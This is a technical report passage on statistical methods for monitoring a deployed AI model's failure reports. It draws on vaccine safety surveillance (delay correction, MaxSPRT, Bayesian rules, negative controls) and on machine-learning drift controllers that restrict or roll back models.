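The old model's record is complete, but some reports about the new model's latest sessions have not yet arrived. Comparing the two directly makes the new model look better than it is. The operator can correct this by counting only the share of each day's expected reports that should have arrived by now:

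expected count so far = sum over days of (that day's full expected count × share due by now)

Suppose a model is expected to have one reported failure a day, with 40% of reports arriving on the day of the failure, 70% by the end of the next day, 90% by the day after that and the rest one day later. After three days, the expected count is 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.4 = 2 reports, instead of 3. If the failure rate is doubled, 4 reports arrive on average, so the ratio of observed to expected reports is 2 with the correction for delay and 1.33 without it. By day 10, the uncorrected ratio is 1.8, so the correction matters most just after launch.

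*Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* used this method with insurance claims, which can take three to six months or more to become available. The researchers estimated the delays from earlier claims, choosing a period when claims arrived relatively quickly. Assuming fast arrival makes the expected count larger, which guards against false alarms but makes a real rise harder to detect.

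Delays can also vary from week to week. *Surveillance of severe acute respiratory infections using ICD-10 diagnosis codes* compared early versions of Danish hospital data with the complete data four months later:

| Time since the week ended | Share of admissions visible, worst week | Share visible, best week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 41% | 62% |
| 8 days | 87% | 93% |
| 29 days | 96% | 99% |

If an operator assumed 62% completeness in a week when only 41% of reports had arrived, a real rise of 50% would look like no rise. The Danish one-day figures did not show an increase in admissions that occurred between two weeks, and they seemed most vulnerable to delays when hospitals were busy. Likewise, a company's reviewers may fall behind when reports surge.

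A correction for late reports can fail even when it is based on recent delays. *Forecasting COVID-19 activity in Australia to support pandemic response* describes a forecast made on 8 July 2020, when cases in late June appeared to be falling even after such a correction. The forecast predicted a continued decline with unusually little uncertainty, but every later daily count was higher than the forecast predicted.

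According to *Refining Historical Limits Method to Improve Disease Cluster Detection, New York City*, the median delay in case reports was 5 days, but for some diseases it was as long as 24. The city's health department therefore analysed each four-week period again in the following weeks to include late cases. An operator that does the same has to count every repeat as another look at the data when it sets the threshold.

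Delays can also make a monitoring rule look better in testing than it is in use. *Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance* warns that tests on finalised data show best-case performance. For example, an indicator that gives two weeks' warning but takes a week to arrive gives only one week in practice. To test a rule on past releases, an operator should reconstruct what it knew on each date, which requires storing when each report arrived and when a reviewer confirmed or rejected it.

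### Reports that the operator later removes

An alarm can also rest on reports that reviewers later reject. Silva and Maro's robust alpha spending raises the alarm thresholds to allow for a set number of rejected reports. Higher thresholds reduce power, so the method also lengthens the monitoring period until power reaches its target.

They tested the method on simulated data with a planned false alarm rate of 5% and a target of at least 90% power to detect a doubled risk. Each setting had 1,000 runs. Besides the Poisson model, they covered comparisons between two equally large groups, where the error consists of recording an event in the wrong group. They also covered comparisons with a historical rate that is itself uncertain, here based on 50 past events. The false alarm rates were:

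| Net number of errors | Two groups, no allowance | Two groups, matching allowance | Uncertain historical rate, no allowance | Uncertain historical rate, matching allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 5.1% | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| 1 | 6.8% | 4.9% | 10.4% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 14.4% | 4.1% | 13.2% | 5.1% |
| 3 | 18.2% | 4.1% | 17.9% | 4.6% |

With 1,000 runs, chance alone could put the observed rate about 1.4 percentage points above or below a true rate of 5%, so the rates with a matching allowance are all consistent with the planned 5%. Power stayed above 90% in every setting. However, if the operator allows for three errors and none occur, an alarm for a doubled risk takes about 50% longer in both designs. For Poisson counts, the increase is 46%, and the planned monitoring period grows from an expected count of 18.4 to 25.

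Real data from nine sites on a known harm show how allowing for errors in the reports can delay an alarm. Of the first 20 events, 16 were in the treated group. The ordinary threshold was 16, so the test raised an alarm at the first look. Allowing for one error raised the threshold to 17, which would have delayed the alarm. The later correction removed an event from the comparison group, which slightly strengthened the evidence against the product.

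Silva and Maro suggest that an allowance of two is enough when about 10% of the data are wrong. They support this with a single simulated series of 120 events. Nine events were in the wrong group, but errors in opposite directions cancelled, so the treated group never had more than one event too many. Removed failure reports don't cancel like this. If 10% of reports are false, an operator should expect to remove 2 of the first 20 and 5 of the first 50. The operator should therefore base the allowance on its own record of removals and use a larger allowance for longer monitoring.

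### Averaging over the detection probability

An operator that doesn't know the detection probability can give it a prior. For each possible failure rate λ, it then averages the Poisson probability of the reports over the possible detection probabilities d:

probability of x reports = sum over d of (prior probability of d × Poisson probability of x with mean exposure × λ × d)

Multiplying the result by the prior for λ and rescaling gives the posterior for the failure rate.

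Take the 19 reports from 10 million sessions. If detection is 10%, the best estimate is 19 failures per million sessions. Suppose instead that the operator is 95% sure that detection lies between 5% and 20%, with 10% as its central estimate. If it has no strong prior view of the failure rate, the uncertainty on a logarithmic scale is approximately:

variance of ln λ = 1/x + s²

Here s is the standard deviation of the operator's prior for ln d, about 0.35 in this example. The 1/x is the chance variation in the count, which shrinks as reports accumulate, but s² stays the same. The table gives 95% ranges for the number of failures per million sessions if reports keep arriving at 1.9 a day:

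| Reports | Detection known to be 10% | Detection probably between 5% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 12 to 30 | 8 to 43 |
| 190 | 16 to 22 | 9 to 39 |
| 1,900 | 18 to 20 | 9 to 38 |

When the probability of detecting a failure is uncertain, going from 190 reports to 1,900 barely narrows the range of plausible failure rates, because reports measure only the product of the failure rate and the detection probability.

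The same approach works for alarms, where the uncertain quantity is the change in detection since the comparison period. Suppose the company gave the new model a more visible report button, and the operator thinks detection is equally likely to be unchanged, 50% higher or twice as high. With the Gamma(2, 2) prior for the rate ratio, 19 reports in 10 days gave a 0.988 probability that the failure rate had risen. Averaging over the three possibilities reduces that probability to 0.69, below all three common alarm thresholds. If reports kept arriving at 1.9 a day indefinitely, the probability would settle at about 0.61 and never reach the lowest threshold, 0.8.

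The probability of a rise of more than 50% falls from 0.73 to 0.24. With the costs used earlier, restriction is justified above 0.20 and rollback above 0.60, so the operator should now restrict the model instead of rolling it back.

### Comparing the remedies

Running the old and new models side by side cancels out any change in reporting that affects both equally, such as a new report button or a general rise in complaints, but it slows detection. If each model gets half of the traffic, a doubled failure rate produces only about a fifth as much evidence per day as it would if the new model got all the traffic and the baseline failure rate were known.

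Comparing two products side by side doesn't correct for publicity that concerns only one of them. In *Semaglutide and Panic Attacks*, Melamed, Parsi‐Zahabi and colleagues (2026) studied reports to the US drug regulator about semaglutide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug. European regulators opened a safety review in July 2023. The share of semaglutide reports mentioning panic attacks rose from 6.7 per 10,000 in 2018–2022 to 42.0 per 10,000 in 2023–2024. Over the whole period, the odds that a report mentioned a panic attack were 2.8 times as high for semaglutide as for dulaglutide, a similar drug, after adjustment for age, sex and reason for treatment. Before July 2023, the ratio was 1.4 (95% interval 0.7 to 2.8).

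Melamed and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with publicity, though the wide interval means the earlier data don't rule out a real doubling. In *Non-parametric Bayesian Mixture Model to Study Adverse Events of COVID-19 Vaccines*, Turfah, Wen and Zhao (2023) expected a similar bias when comparing COVID-19 vaccines with flu vaccines, and used negative controls to adjust for it. Unlike vaccine monitors, an AI operator can randomly assign users to the two models without telling them which one they have, so that publicity about the new model affects both groups.

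Random audits find failures without relying on users to report them. The operator draws sessions at random, has reviewers look for failures, and checks how many of those failures users had reported. The Vaccine Safety Datalink uses health records in a similar way, and according to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, its founders built it largely to overcome the limits of voluntary reports. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) measured under-reporting of reactions to two eye medicines by comparing the rates per 10,000 daily doses from voluntary reports and an active surveillance study.

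Audits take a lot of work when failures are rare. At 10 failures per million sessions, reviewers would have to read 100,000 sessions on average to find one. Even 20 failures give only a rough estimate of the share that users report. If users had reported 2 of the 20, the estimate would be 10%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 32%. Automated screening can find more failures, but the screening tool may have biases of its own. Audits work best for common failures, such as those that occur once in a thousand sessions.

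Adjusting the expected count for delay is cheap if the operator has stored arrival times, but it corrects only for lateness. Where other uncertainties remain, the operator can report the alarm for a range of detection values. For the 19 reports, the Gamma(2, 2) prior and the earlier costs, the results are:

| Change in detection since the comparison period | Probability of any rise in failures | Probability of a rise above 50% | Action |
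|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | Roll back |
| None | 0.99 | 0.73 | Roll back |
| 25% higher | 0.94 | 0.41 | Restrict |
| 50% higher | 0.81 | 0.16 | Continue |
| Doubled | 0.39 | 0.01 | Continue |

The operator can also calculate how large a change in detection would reverse the decision. An increase of about 10% would remove the case for a rollback, but it would take an increase of about 45% to remove the case for a restriction.

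The vaccine makers' experience is a reason to test only a few assumptions about how many cases go unreported. Serradell and colleagues report that companies recalculated their ratios of observed to expected cases as if people had reported only 50% or 25% of cases, which multiplies a ratio by two or four. Under the 25% assumption, an event reported at 0.3 times the expected rate appears to occur at 1.2 times that rate. Because companies also varied case definitions, time windows and background rates, some were producing about 300 estimates for 45 conditions in early 2021 and more than 600 by late 2023, often with inconsistent results. An AI operator could instead choose three or four values for the share of failures reported before releasing a model, based on audits and on how much reporting changed after past launches.

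## Tests on health data where the right answer is known

Nobody knows the true rate ratio of a product in everyday use, so a company can't tell how often its own alarms are right. Researchers therefore measure a rule's false alarm rate and power on data for which they know the ratio or can reasonably assume one.

### How to grade a monitoring rule

The simplest test uses simulated data. The researcher picks a ratio, generates thousands of series of counts and records how often the rule raises an alarm. These counts follow the Poisson model exactly unless the researcher builds in a fault, so a simulation mostly shows how the rule performs when its assumptions hold.

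Negative controls are outcomes that researchers believe the product doesn't affect, such as a bruised toe after a flu vaccination. Researchers use them to test a rule on real, imperfect health records, taking the true ratio to be 1 and counting every alarm as false. If a rule raises an alarm for 17 of 93 negative controls, its estimated false alarm rate is 18%.

To measure power, researchers need positive controls, which are outcomes whose ratio is known to be raised. Suling and Pigeot describe a test with real positive controls by Brown and colleagues, who ran MaxSPRT on six years of records from about 8 million insured people. It detected the known harms of four of five drugs and raised no alarm for two drugs chosen as negative controls. Two drugs are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since a rule with a 30% false alarm rate would raise no alarm for either about half the time.

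*Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (Schuemie, Bu and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons for avoiding real positive controls. Few vaccine harms are well established, nobody knows their exact size, and doctors and regulators act to reduce a known harm, which hides it in later data.

Bu and colleagues instead make synthetic positive controls by multiplying the estimates for negative controls by a chosen true ratio. If the estimated ratio for a negative control is 1.1, the estimate for a synthetic harm with a true ratio of 2 is 2.2. In the study's protocol, Bu, Hripcsak and colleagues concede that this assumes the bias is the same whatever the size of the true effect, which is unlikely to hold in practice.

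The shift also makes synthetic harms harder to detect than real harms of the same size. For Poisson counts, shifting the ratio to 2 has the same effect as keeping the number of events the same and halving the expected count. A real doubling would double the events and leave the expected count unchanged, which would provide about twice as much evidence. Tests on synthetic harms therefore probably make the rules look slower than they would be on real ones.

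### A Bayesian rule and MaxSPRT on simulated counts

Li and colleagues simulated vaccination programmes without bias, so their results reflect only the choice of rule. Each programme gave 50,000 doses before each of ten looks and counted adverse events in the eight days after vaccination. The simulations used three background rates and true ratios of 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2, with 1,000 runs for each combination. The ranges below cover the Bayesian rule with five gamma priors, from narrow to wide.

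| Events expected between looks | False alarm rate, Bayesian | False alarm rate, MaxSPRT | 20% rise missed, Bayesian | 20% rise missed, MaxSPRT | Average looks to alarm for a 20% rise, Bayesian | Average looks to alarm for a 20% rise, MaxSPRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6–10% | 1.6% | 48–56% | 79% | 4.7–5.7 | 6.1 |
| 14 | 6–10% | 0.8% | 26–29% | 62% | 4.4–5.1 | 6.2 |
| 28 | 9–11% | 0.6% | 6% | 29% | 3.8–4.1 | 5.6 |

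Neither rule missed a doubled rate. When the rate rose by 50%, the choice of rule mattered only at the lowest background rate, where MaxSPRT missed 13% of the rises and the Bayesian rule missed 2–3%.

Part of the Bayesian rule's advantage comes from its laxer threshold. The average times to an alarm also exclude runs that never produced one. At the lowest background rate, MaxSPRT raised no alarm in 79% of runs with a 20% rise. Counting each of those runs as ten looks would increase its average from 6.1 looks to more than 7.9.

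In the real data on seizures after flu vaccination, the Bayesian rule's two-week lead would have been shorter if MaxSPRT had not narrowly missed its threshold in week 12. There had been 9 seizures by then, where 3.4 were expected, and the MaxSPRT statistic was 3.22 against a threshold of 3.47. Six more seizures the following week raised the statistic to 8.54. By week 27 there had been 26 seizures, where 8.8 were expected. Because the true ratio is unknown, this example shows which rule was faster but not which was more accurate.

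Researchers can also alter real reports to see how stable an alarm is. *Signal detection of adverse events in medical devices using natural language processing* simulated 1,000 versions of a set of reports about pelvic mesh, a surgical implant, each with plausible errors in whether reports were classified as pain. A Bayesian method and MaxSPRT both raised an alarm in every version. The Bayesian alarm came earlier than in the original data in 42% of versions and later in under 2%. The MaxSPRT alarm came earlier in 21% and later in 17%.

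### Calibrating MaxSPRT with negative controls

Schuemie and colleagues measured bias in real records with a method they call *empirical calibration*. They used US electronic health records on people vaccinated against swine flu between September 2009 and May 2010, and tested 93 negative controls at nine monthly looks. They compared the 28 days after vaccination with two different baselines:

- The *historical comparator* was the rate of the same outcome a year earlier, in the 28 days after a randomly chosen outpatient visit, adjusted for age and sex.
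- The *self-controlled* comparison used other periods in the same people's records, leaving out the 30 days before vaccination.

Their model of an estimate has three parts:

estimated log ratio = true log ratio + bias + chance error

The bias varies between outcomes and follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a negative control, the true log ratio is 0. The number of events determines the size of the chance error, so the remaining variation among the 93 estimates gives μ and σ.

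Schuemie and colleagues then recalculated the MaxSPRT threshold by simulation. For each simulated series, they drew biases from the fitted distribution, multiplied the expected counts by e^bias, generated the event counts and recorded the highest value of the statistic. The threshold is the value that at most 5% of the series exceed. It changes at each look as more data improve the estimates of μ and σ. When they tested a negative control, they fitted the distribution without it.

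| Method | False alarm rate, historical comparator | False alarm rate, self-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 28.0% | 4.3% |
| MaxSPRT only | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| Calibration only | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| Both | 5.4% | 4.3% |

With the historical comparator, correcting for bias reduced false alarms more than correcting for repeated looks did, and only the two together brought the rate close to 5%. The rate with both corrections was 5.4%, but this is based on only 5 alarms out of 93 and has a 95% interval of about 2% to 12%. The self-controlled comparison had almost no bias to correct. Schuemie and colleagues say that without the negative controls they could not have known this, or guessed that the historical comparison was still so biased after its adjustments.

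The tests on real data used no positive controls, so the evidence on how calibration affects power comes only from simulations. In those, calibration often made the test miss more true rises when bias was present, but made little difference when there was no bias.

The loss of power may remain even with unlimited data. In one simulated setting, the bias had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. With unlimited data, a single calibrated test at the 5% level would flag only apparent ratios above e^(1.645 × 0.2), or 1.39, and would miss a true 20% rise 77% of the time. In another setting, the mean and standard deviation were both 0.2, which raises the threshold to 1.70.

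### Subtracting the bias from a posterior

Bu and colleagues built the same idea into a Bayesian rule. At each monthly look, they:

1. Estimate the log ratio for every negative control from the data so far.
2. Fit a normal distribution to the biases, allowing for the chance error in each estimate.
3. Calculate the posterior for the log ratio of the outcome under surveillance, which still includes its bias.
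4. Draw a random value from that posterior and a random bias from the fitted distribution, subtract the bias from the value, and repeat until they have 1,000 corrected values.
5. Raise an alarm if the share of corrected values above 0 exceeds the threshold, such as 0.95.

The correction shifts the posterior by the average bias and widens it to reflect uncertainty about the bias in this particular outcome. In the running example, 19 reports in 10 days gave a 0.988 probability of a raised rate. If the negative controls showed an average bias of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the probability would fall to 0.96. If the average bias were 0.2 as well, meaning estimates were typically 22% too high, the probability would fall to 0.87, below the 0.95 alarm threshold.

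### Results from six databases

Bu and colleagues tested the rule on six US databases of insurance claims and health records, which cover more than 360 million people. They replayed the data month by month for vaccines against swine flu, seasonal flu, human papillomavirus (HPV) and shingles. For each vaccine they used the same 93 negative controls, such as chronic pancreatitis and leukaemia, and made synthetic positive controls with ratios of 1.5, 2 and 4. They tried four versions of the historical comparison and five of the self-controlled one. They set MaxSPRT's threshold using the schedule on which the data actually arrived, which gave it an advantage no real monitor would have.

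Bu and colleagues present the HPV vaccine as a typical example, using insurance claims for about 378,000 vaccinated people. In the two historical comparisons that did not adjust for age and sex, MaxSPRT's false alarm rate exceeded 50%, although the intended rate was 5%. The corrected Bayesian rule, with a 0.95 threshold, stayed near 5% across the designs. In the group's summary slides, the rates are about 27% for MaxSPRT and 5% for the corrected Bayesian rule.

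A stricter threshold would also reduce false alarms, so Bu and colleagues adjusted the Bayesian threshold until both rules had about the same false alarm rate, then compared them again. The Bayesian rule now had more power in most cases, especially for ratios of 1.5 and 2. It detected half of the positive controls sooner than MaxSPRT did in almost all designs, and was only slightly slower in the rest. But they matched the rules at MaxSPRT's own false alarm rate, which in the worst designs was far higher than any monitor would accept. Their protocol had specified measuring the time to detect 80% of the positive controls instead of half.

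They also compared how accurate the estimated ratios were in the 3,352 analyses where MaxSPRT's best-fitting ratio existed. The errors below are on the logarithmic scale.

| Measure | Corrected Bayesian | Best-fitting ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error, average | 0.709 | 3.394 |
| Mean squared error, median | 0.408 | 0.597 |
| Mean squared error, 90th percentile | 1.596 | 8.107 |
| 95% intervals containing a true ratio of 1 | 95.3% | 68.2% |
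| 95% intervals containing a true ratio of 4 | 92.5% | 67.7% |

The Bayesian estimates have a 79% lower average error but only a 32% lower median error. Much of the difference in the averages therefore comes from a minority of analyses in which the best-fitting ratio was very far from the true value, as can happen with very few events. The prior pulls such estimates towards 1 even without bias correction. The intervals are better evidence for the correction, because ordinary intervals missed the true ratio about a third of the time instead of the intended 5%.

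Bu and colleagues also tried both rules on a suspected real harm. An earlier study of 44 cases had found that Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, was 2.84 times as frequent after the shingles vaccine (95% interval 1.53 to 5.27). The database Bu and colleagues used had only six cases, two in the 42 days after vaccination and four in the comparison period, and neither rule raised an alarm over 12 monthly looks. The corrected estimate was 2.82 (interval 0.43 to 19.0), and the best-fitting ratio was 4.85 (interval 0.56 to 41.6). The corrected estimate is very close to the earlier result, but its interval is so wide that the match could easily be luck. Bu and colleagues estimate that they would have needed at least 20 cases. An operator watching for a very rare failure would have the same difficulty, because correcting for bias doesn't make up for a lack of reports.

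### Bayesian updating or bias correction?

Most of the reduction in false alarms comes from the bias correction. When Bu and colleagues ran the Bayesian rule without it, the rule still raised fewer false alarms than MaxSPRT in many designs, but the improvement was smaller. In Li and colleagues' simulations, where there was no bias, the Bayesian rule raised more false alarms than MaxSPRT. Schuemie and colleagues brought MaxSPRT's false alarm rate down to 5.4% by calibrating it, without Bayesian updating. An operator who prefers MaxSPRT can therefore keep it and still correct for bias.

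The main benefit of Bayesian updating is that the operator needn't plan how long to monitor. In Bu and colleagues' simulation, monitoring past the planned end raised MaxSPRT's false alarm rate to 6.6%, from 4.6% with the right plan. Planning for 36 looks at the data when it ended after 24 lowered the rate to 4.0%. With 500 runs, chance alone could move a true 5% rate to between about 3% and 7%. The direction of these changes is certain, because a longer plan sets a higher threshold for an alarm, but the changes are tiny compared with a false alarm rate above 50% caused by bias.

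The choice of comparison can matter as much as the choice of rule. In the swine flu data, switching from the historical to the self-controlled comparison reduced the uncorrected false alarm rate from 28.0% to 4.3%. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Using Routinely Collected Healthcare Data* compares designs after calibration and reports that self-controlled designs were usually the fastest to detect half of the positive controls. Historical comparisons were faster in some cases, including for seasonal flu vaccines and larger effects.

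Bu and colleagues show in another simulation why historical comparisons go wrong. The true ratio was 2, but the background rate in the historical year was about half the current rate, so a direct comparison would give a ratio of about 4. An AI operator who compares a new model with the old model's record from last year can be misled in the same way.

### Are the negative controls really unaffected?

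The correction depends on the assumptions that the product doesn't affect the negative controls and that their biases resemble the bias in the outcome under surveillance.

The first assumption rests mostly on a lack of evidence against it. The researchers looked for outcomes that the literature, product labels and voluntary reports did not link to the vaccines, and matched them to suspected side effects by how common they were and how often hospitals recorded them. According to *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods*, three clinical experts then reviewed the candidates to produce the final list of 93.

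If the vaccine causes some of these outcomes, the method treats the harm as bias and becomes less sensitive. Suppose the data are otherwise unbiased, but the vaccine doubles the rate of 10 of the 93 controls. The fitted distribution would have a mean of 0.07 and a standard deviation of 0.21. Under the 0.95 rule, an apparent ratio below about 1.5 would never raise an alarm, however much data arrived.

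The second assumption is harder to check. Schuemie and colleagues call it "a leap of faith", though a smaller one than assuming no bias at all. Their test of one control against the others shows that the correction works for outcomes chosen the same way as the controls, but a suspected side effect may differ because doctors look for it. After the television coverage of venlafaxine in New Zealand, reports of suicidal thoughts rose 60-fold and reports of dizziness 35-fold. If a monitor had used dizziness as its only negative control, the correction would have left an apparent ratio of 1.7 for suicidal thoughts, even if the whole increase came from publicity.

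### What could serve as controls for an AI model?

The suggestions in this part are proposals based on the health studies.

An operator could check whether users have become more likely to report problems by tracking complaints that the update can't have caused, such as billing errors and failed logins. This works only if users send these complaints through the same report button as harmful answers. If these complaints also rise by 20% after launch, a more visible button is a likely explanation. The check wouldn't detect the effect of publicity about harmful answers, because a news story about dangerous advice doesn't prompt people to report billing errors.

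A closer match would be harmful answers from a part of the service that still runs on the old model. Suppose a company updates its text chat but leaves voice conversations on the old version. A rise in reports about voice answers couldn't come from the new model, but it could come from news coverage or a change in how reviewers confirm reports. The company would have to check that the same kinds of users and requests still reach the voice service.

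*Generational safety profiles of BTK inhibitors* uses negative controls with voluntary reports, the health data most like complaints about AI. It checks for reporting bias across the whole database using five events with no known link to this class of cancer drugs, including acne and tinnitus. Five controls can reveal a serious fault but are too few to fit a bias distribution. Even if the controls had no random error, the true standard deviation of the bias could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. With 93 controls, it would be within about 17% of the estimate.

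Operators could also compare two groups that should not differ. To check its methods, *Long COVID after breakthrough SARS-CoV-2 infection* compared about 605,000 people who had a flu vaccine on odd-numbered days with about 571,000 who had one on even-numbered days. An AI operator could split users of the same model by odd and even account numbers and run its alarm rule on the two groups. Too many alarms over repeated splits would point to duplicate reports, faulty logs or a threshold that is too low. This check can't measure the effect of publicity about a new model, because both groups use the same model.

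Past releases could supply that missing information. If random audits show that an earlier update left the rate of some kind of failure unchanged, any rise in reports of that failure after the update is bias, from causes such as novelty and press coverage. Ten kinds of failure from each of five releases would give 50 estimates of this bias, but they would be less informative than 50 independent controls because all the failures in one release share the same publicity.

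For positive controls, an operator could replay the old model's stored reports and add extra reports drawn at random from the same record. Adding 50% more reports would simulate a ratio of 1.5, and doubling the number would simulate a ratio of 2. Unlike shifted estimates, these series would contain as many reports as a real rise of that size would produce. The operator should give each added report a realistic arrival delay.

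An AI operator would also need to learn the bias distribution sooner than vaccine monitors do. Bu and colleagues played down their results from the first four months because the data were too sparse for stable estimates. A company that may have to withdraw a model within days can't wait that long, so it would have to fit the distribution to past releases before launch and update it as reports on the new model's controls arrive.

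## Experiments on machine-learning systems

The health studies measured how well a rule determines when to raise an alarm. In several 2026 experiments on machine-learning systems, the rule also restricts, retrains or rolls back a model after an alarm, while data keep arriving. Most of these experiments use classifiers, models that sort inputs such as images or weather records into categories. Researchers can check each of a classifier's predictions against the correct answer, called the *label*.

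### Drift2Act: an upper limit on the current error rate

Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, built Drift2Act, a program that watches a classifier for drift, meaning a change in the data that makes the classifier less accurate. At each step the program draws a random sample from the last 1,024 predictions, obtains their labels and calculates an upper limit on the error rate among all 1,024:

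upper limit = share of errors in the sample + √(ln(π²n²/(6δ)) / (2n))

Here n is the number of labels and δ is the allowed chance that the limit is ever too low. The second term is a safety margin based on Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far the average of a random sample is likely to stray from the true average. To make the limit anytime-valid, Lamaakal and colleagues divide δ among all possible sample sizes in proportion to 1/n². They divide δ among the time steps in the same way, so the margin slowly widens as monitoring continues.

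The program then compares the upper limit with a target error rate, set at 20% in the experiments. If the limit is at or below the target, the program chooses among minor actions: doing nothing, adjusting the classifier's stated confidence, making a small update or requesting more labels. If the limit is above the target, the program passes selected inputs to a fallback such as human review and schedules a rollback. It must wait 400 steps between rollbacks and 800 between retrainings, which represents the time engineers need to train, check and approve a model. If the last rollback was too recent, the program retrains the classifier instead, provided that 800 steps have passed since the last retraining. The experiments assign a penalty of 12 units to a retraining, 1.5 to a rollback and 0.3 to each step in fallback.

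The tests used three streams of images. The first consists of tissue slides from several hospitals, whose equipment produces slightly different images. The second moves between sketches, clip art, paintings, photographs and quick drawings of the same kinds of object. For the third, the researchers altered ordinary photographs and their labels. Labels arrived 50 steps late. A step counted as a violation if the classifier's error rate on the inputs it still handled was above 20%.

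| Policy | Slides: violations | Slides: cost | Drawings and photos: violations | Drawings and photos: cost | Altered photos: violations | Altered photos: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm, no action | 46 | 3.2 | 63 | 4.1 | 52 | 2.6 |
| Update at every step | 3 | 58.0 | 6 | 64.0 | 4 | 52.0 |
| Retrain on a schedule | 9 | 41.5 | 14 | 45.0 | 10 | 36.0 |
| Drift2Act without the upper limit | 7 | 18.7 | 11 | 22.5 | 8 | 16.8 |
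| Drift2Act | 0 | 24.6 | 1 | 29.8 | 0 | 21.2 |

Adding the upper limit removed nearly all violations but raised cost by 26% to 32%. On the slides, the policy that only raised alarms detected the drift almost as fast as Drift2Act (22 steps versus 20) but took much longer to recover (210 steps versus 62), so most of the benefit came from acting on the alarm.

However, some of the published figures are inconsistent. Lamaakal and colleagues define recovery time as the number of steps from the start of the drift until the error rate is 20% or lower. A stream without violations should then have a recovery time of zero, but they report 62 steps for the slides and 58 for the altered photos.

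The margin is also hard to reconcile with the reported costs. The program requests at most 64 labels at a time, which gives a margin of at least 30 percentage points when δ is 5%. The upper limit would therefore exceed 20% even if all 64 predictions were correct, and the program would be in fallback at every step. Yet the reported cost for the slides allows at most 82 steps in fallback. The program presumably pooled labels from many steps, but the published algorithm calculates the limit from each step's sample alone. The near-zero violation counts need independent replication before an operator relies on them.

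### Why failure reports can't replace random labels

The upper limit is valid only if the program picks predictions uniformly at random from the recent window, independently of labels it has not yet seen. Voluntary reports break this condition because users usually send them after noticing a failure. If an operator used 64 confirmed reports as its sample, the error rate would appear to be 100%, whatever the true rate. Counting every unreported session as a success makes the error rate look too low. With a detection probability of 10%, a true error rate of 30% would look like 3%, and the program would keep the model in full service.

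Failure reports can still help operators decide when to check a model. Drift2Act uses warning signs to set how many labels it requests, but not to choose which predictions are labeled. An operator could similarly respond to a burst of complaints by having reviewers read a larger random sample of sessions.

Late labels weaken the protection even when the sample is random. When Lamaakal and colleagues doubled the label delay on the slides from 50 steps to 100, recovery took 78 steps instead of 62, and one violation occurred.

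### Retrain-Alert-Rollback: a trial before every release

The policy that Sadeghian and colleagues tested, Retrain-Alert-Rollback, treats a newly trained model as suspect until it has served real traffic. Software engineers call such a trial a *canary release*. In the first stage, the new model handles 20% of the inputs until 300 of its predictions have labels. In the second, it handles all inputs until 600 more have labels, while the old model makes predictions in the background for comparison. Three conditions trigger a rollback:

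- The new model's accuracy is below the old model's by more than a set margin.
- The incoming data look corrupted, for example because a sensor reading has frozen or many values are missing.
- The new model does worse than always guessing the most common category.

A model that avoids all three still has to show some evidence of being better. Only inputs on which exactly one of the two models is right count for this purpose. If the new model wins a of them and the old one wins b, the policy promotes the new model when:

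(a − b)/√(a + b) ≥ 1

With 60 such inputs, the standard requires a score of at least 34 to 26. Two equally good models would meet it about 16% of the time, so it is much less strict than a 5% test. The policy also compares accuracy several times during each stage without correcting for the repeated comparisons. Sadeghian and colleagues acknowledge that this increases needless rollbacks and name alpha spending as one remedy.

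After a rollback for corrupted data, the policy blocks all retraining until the data have been clean for 200 inputs or a time limit expires. After a rollback for poor accuracy, the block is shorter, and the policy can lift it early if the old model's accuracy falls sharply.

The experiments tested the policy on 13 streams of between about 18,000 and 1 million inputs. Eight are public datasets: electricity prices, forest cover, weather, airline delays, poker hands and three sets of insect sensor readings. The other five have artificially added sudden, gradual or recurring drift, corrupted data, or a burst of corruption followed by real drift. Every policy used the same kind of model, a decision tree that grows as data arrive, and labels came 800 inputs late. The score was the number of correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks.

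### The expected advantage did not appear

Before the main runs, Sadeghian and colleagues predicted that a policy with all three responses would never be meaningfully worse than simpler policies, and would be much better when labels were scarce, retraining was heavily penalized or data were corrupted. When a retraining was penalized as much as one wrong prediction, a policy that retrained on a schedule or at every alarm had the best average score on each of the 13 streams. The three-response policy did not beat all of the main alternatives on any stream.

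It had a clear advantage only when retraining was much more expensive. On four streams there was a range of costs in which it beat retraining at every alarm, retraining on a schedule and doing nothing:

| Stream | Cost of one retraining, in wrong predictions |
|---|---|
| Electricity prices, with corruption followed by drift | 41 to 1,013 |
| Forest cover | 146 to 1,706 |
| Forest cover, with added gradual drift | 162 to 1,984 |
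| Electricity prices, with added sudden drift | 237 to 961 |

When the penalty for retraining is below each range, frequent retraining performs best, and when it is above the range, doing nothing performs best. A simpler policy that retrained only when the expected gain in accuracy exceeded the penalty also did well. It beat the three-response policy on 10 of the 13 streams when the penalty for each retraining was equivalent to 10 wrong predictions or fewer.

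The lowest penalty tested counted each retraining as one wrong prediction. At that penalty, removing the trial release, and with it the possibility of rollback, raised the score on 11 of the 13 streams. In a separate comparison, adding the trial to a policy that retrained at every alarm reduced the score on the forest data by about 18,600 over 581,012 predictions. The trial rejected many models that would have improved accuracy, with up to 57 rollbacks in a single run.

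Delay was part of the problem, because waiting for labels, retraining and completing both stages takes about 6,400 inputs, and the old model still makes many of the predictions during that time. On some streams the data changed again before the process finished. A company whose model is used in new ways every week would have the same difficulty with a month-long trial.

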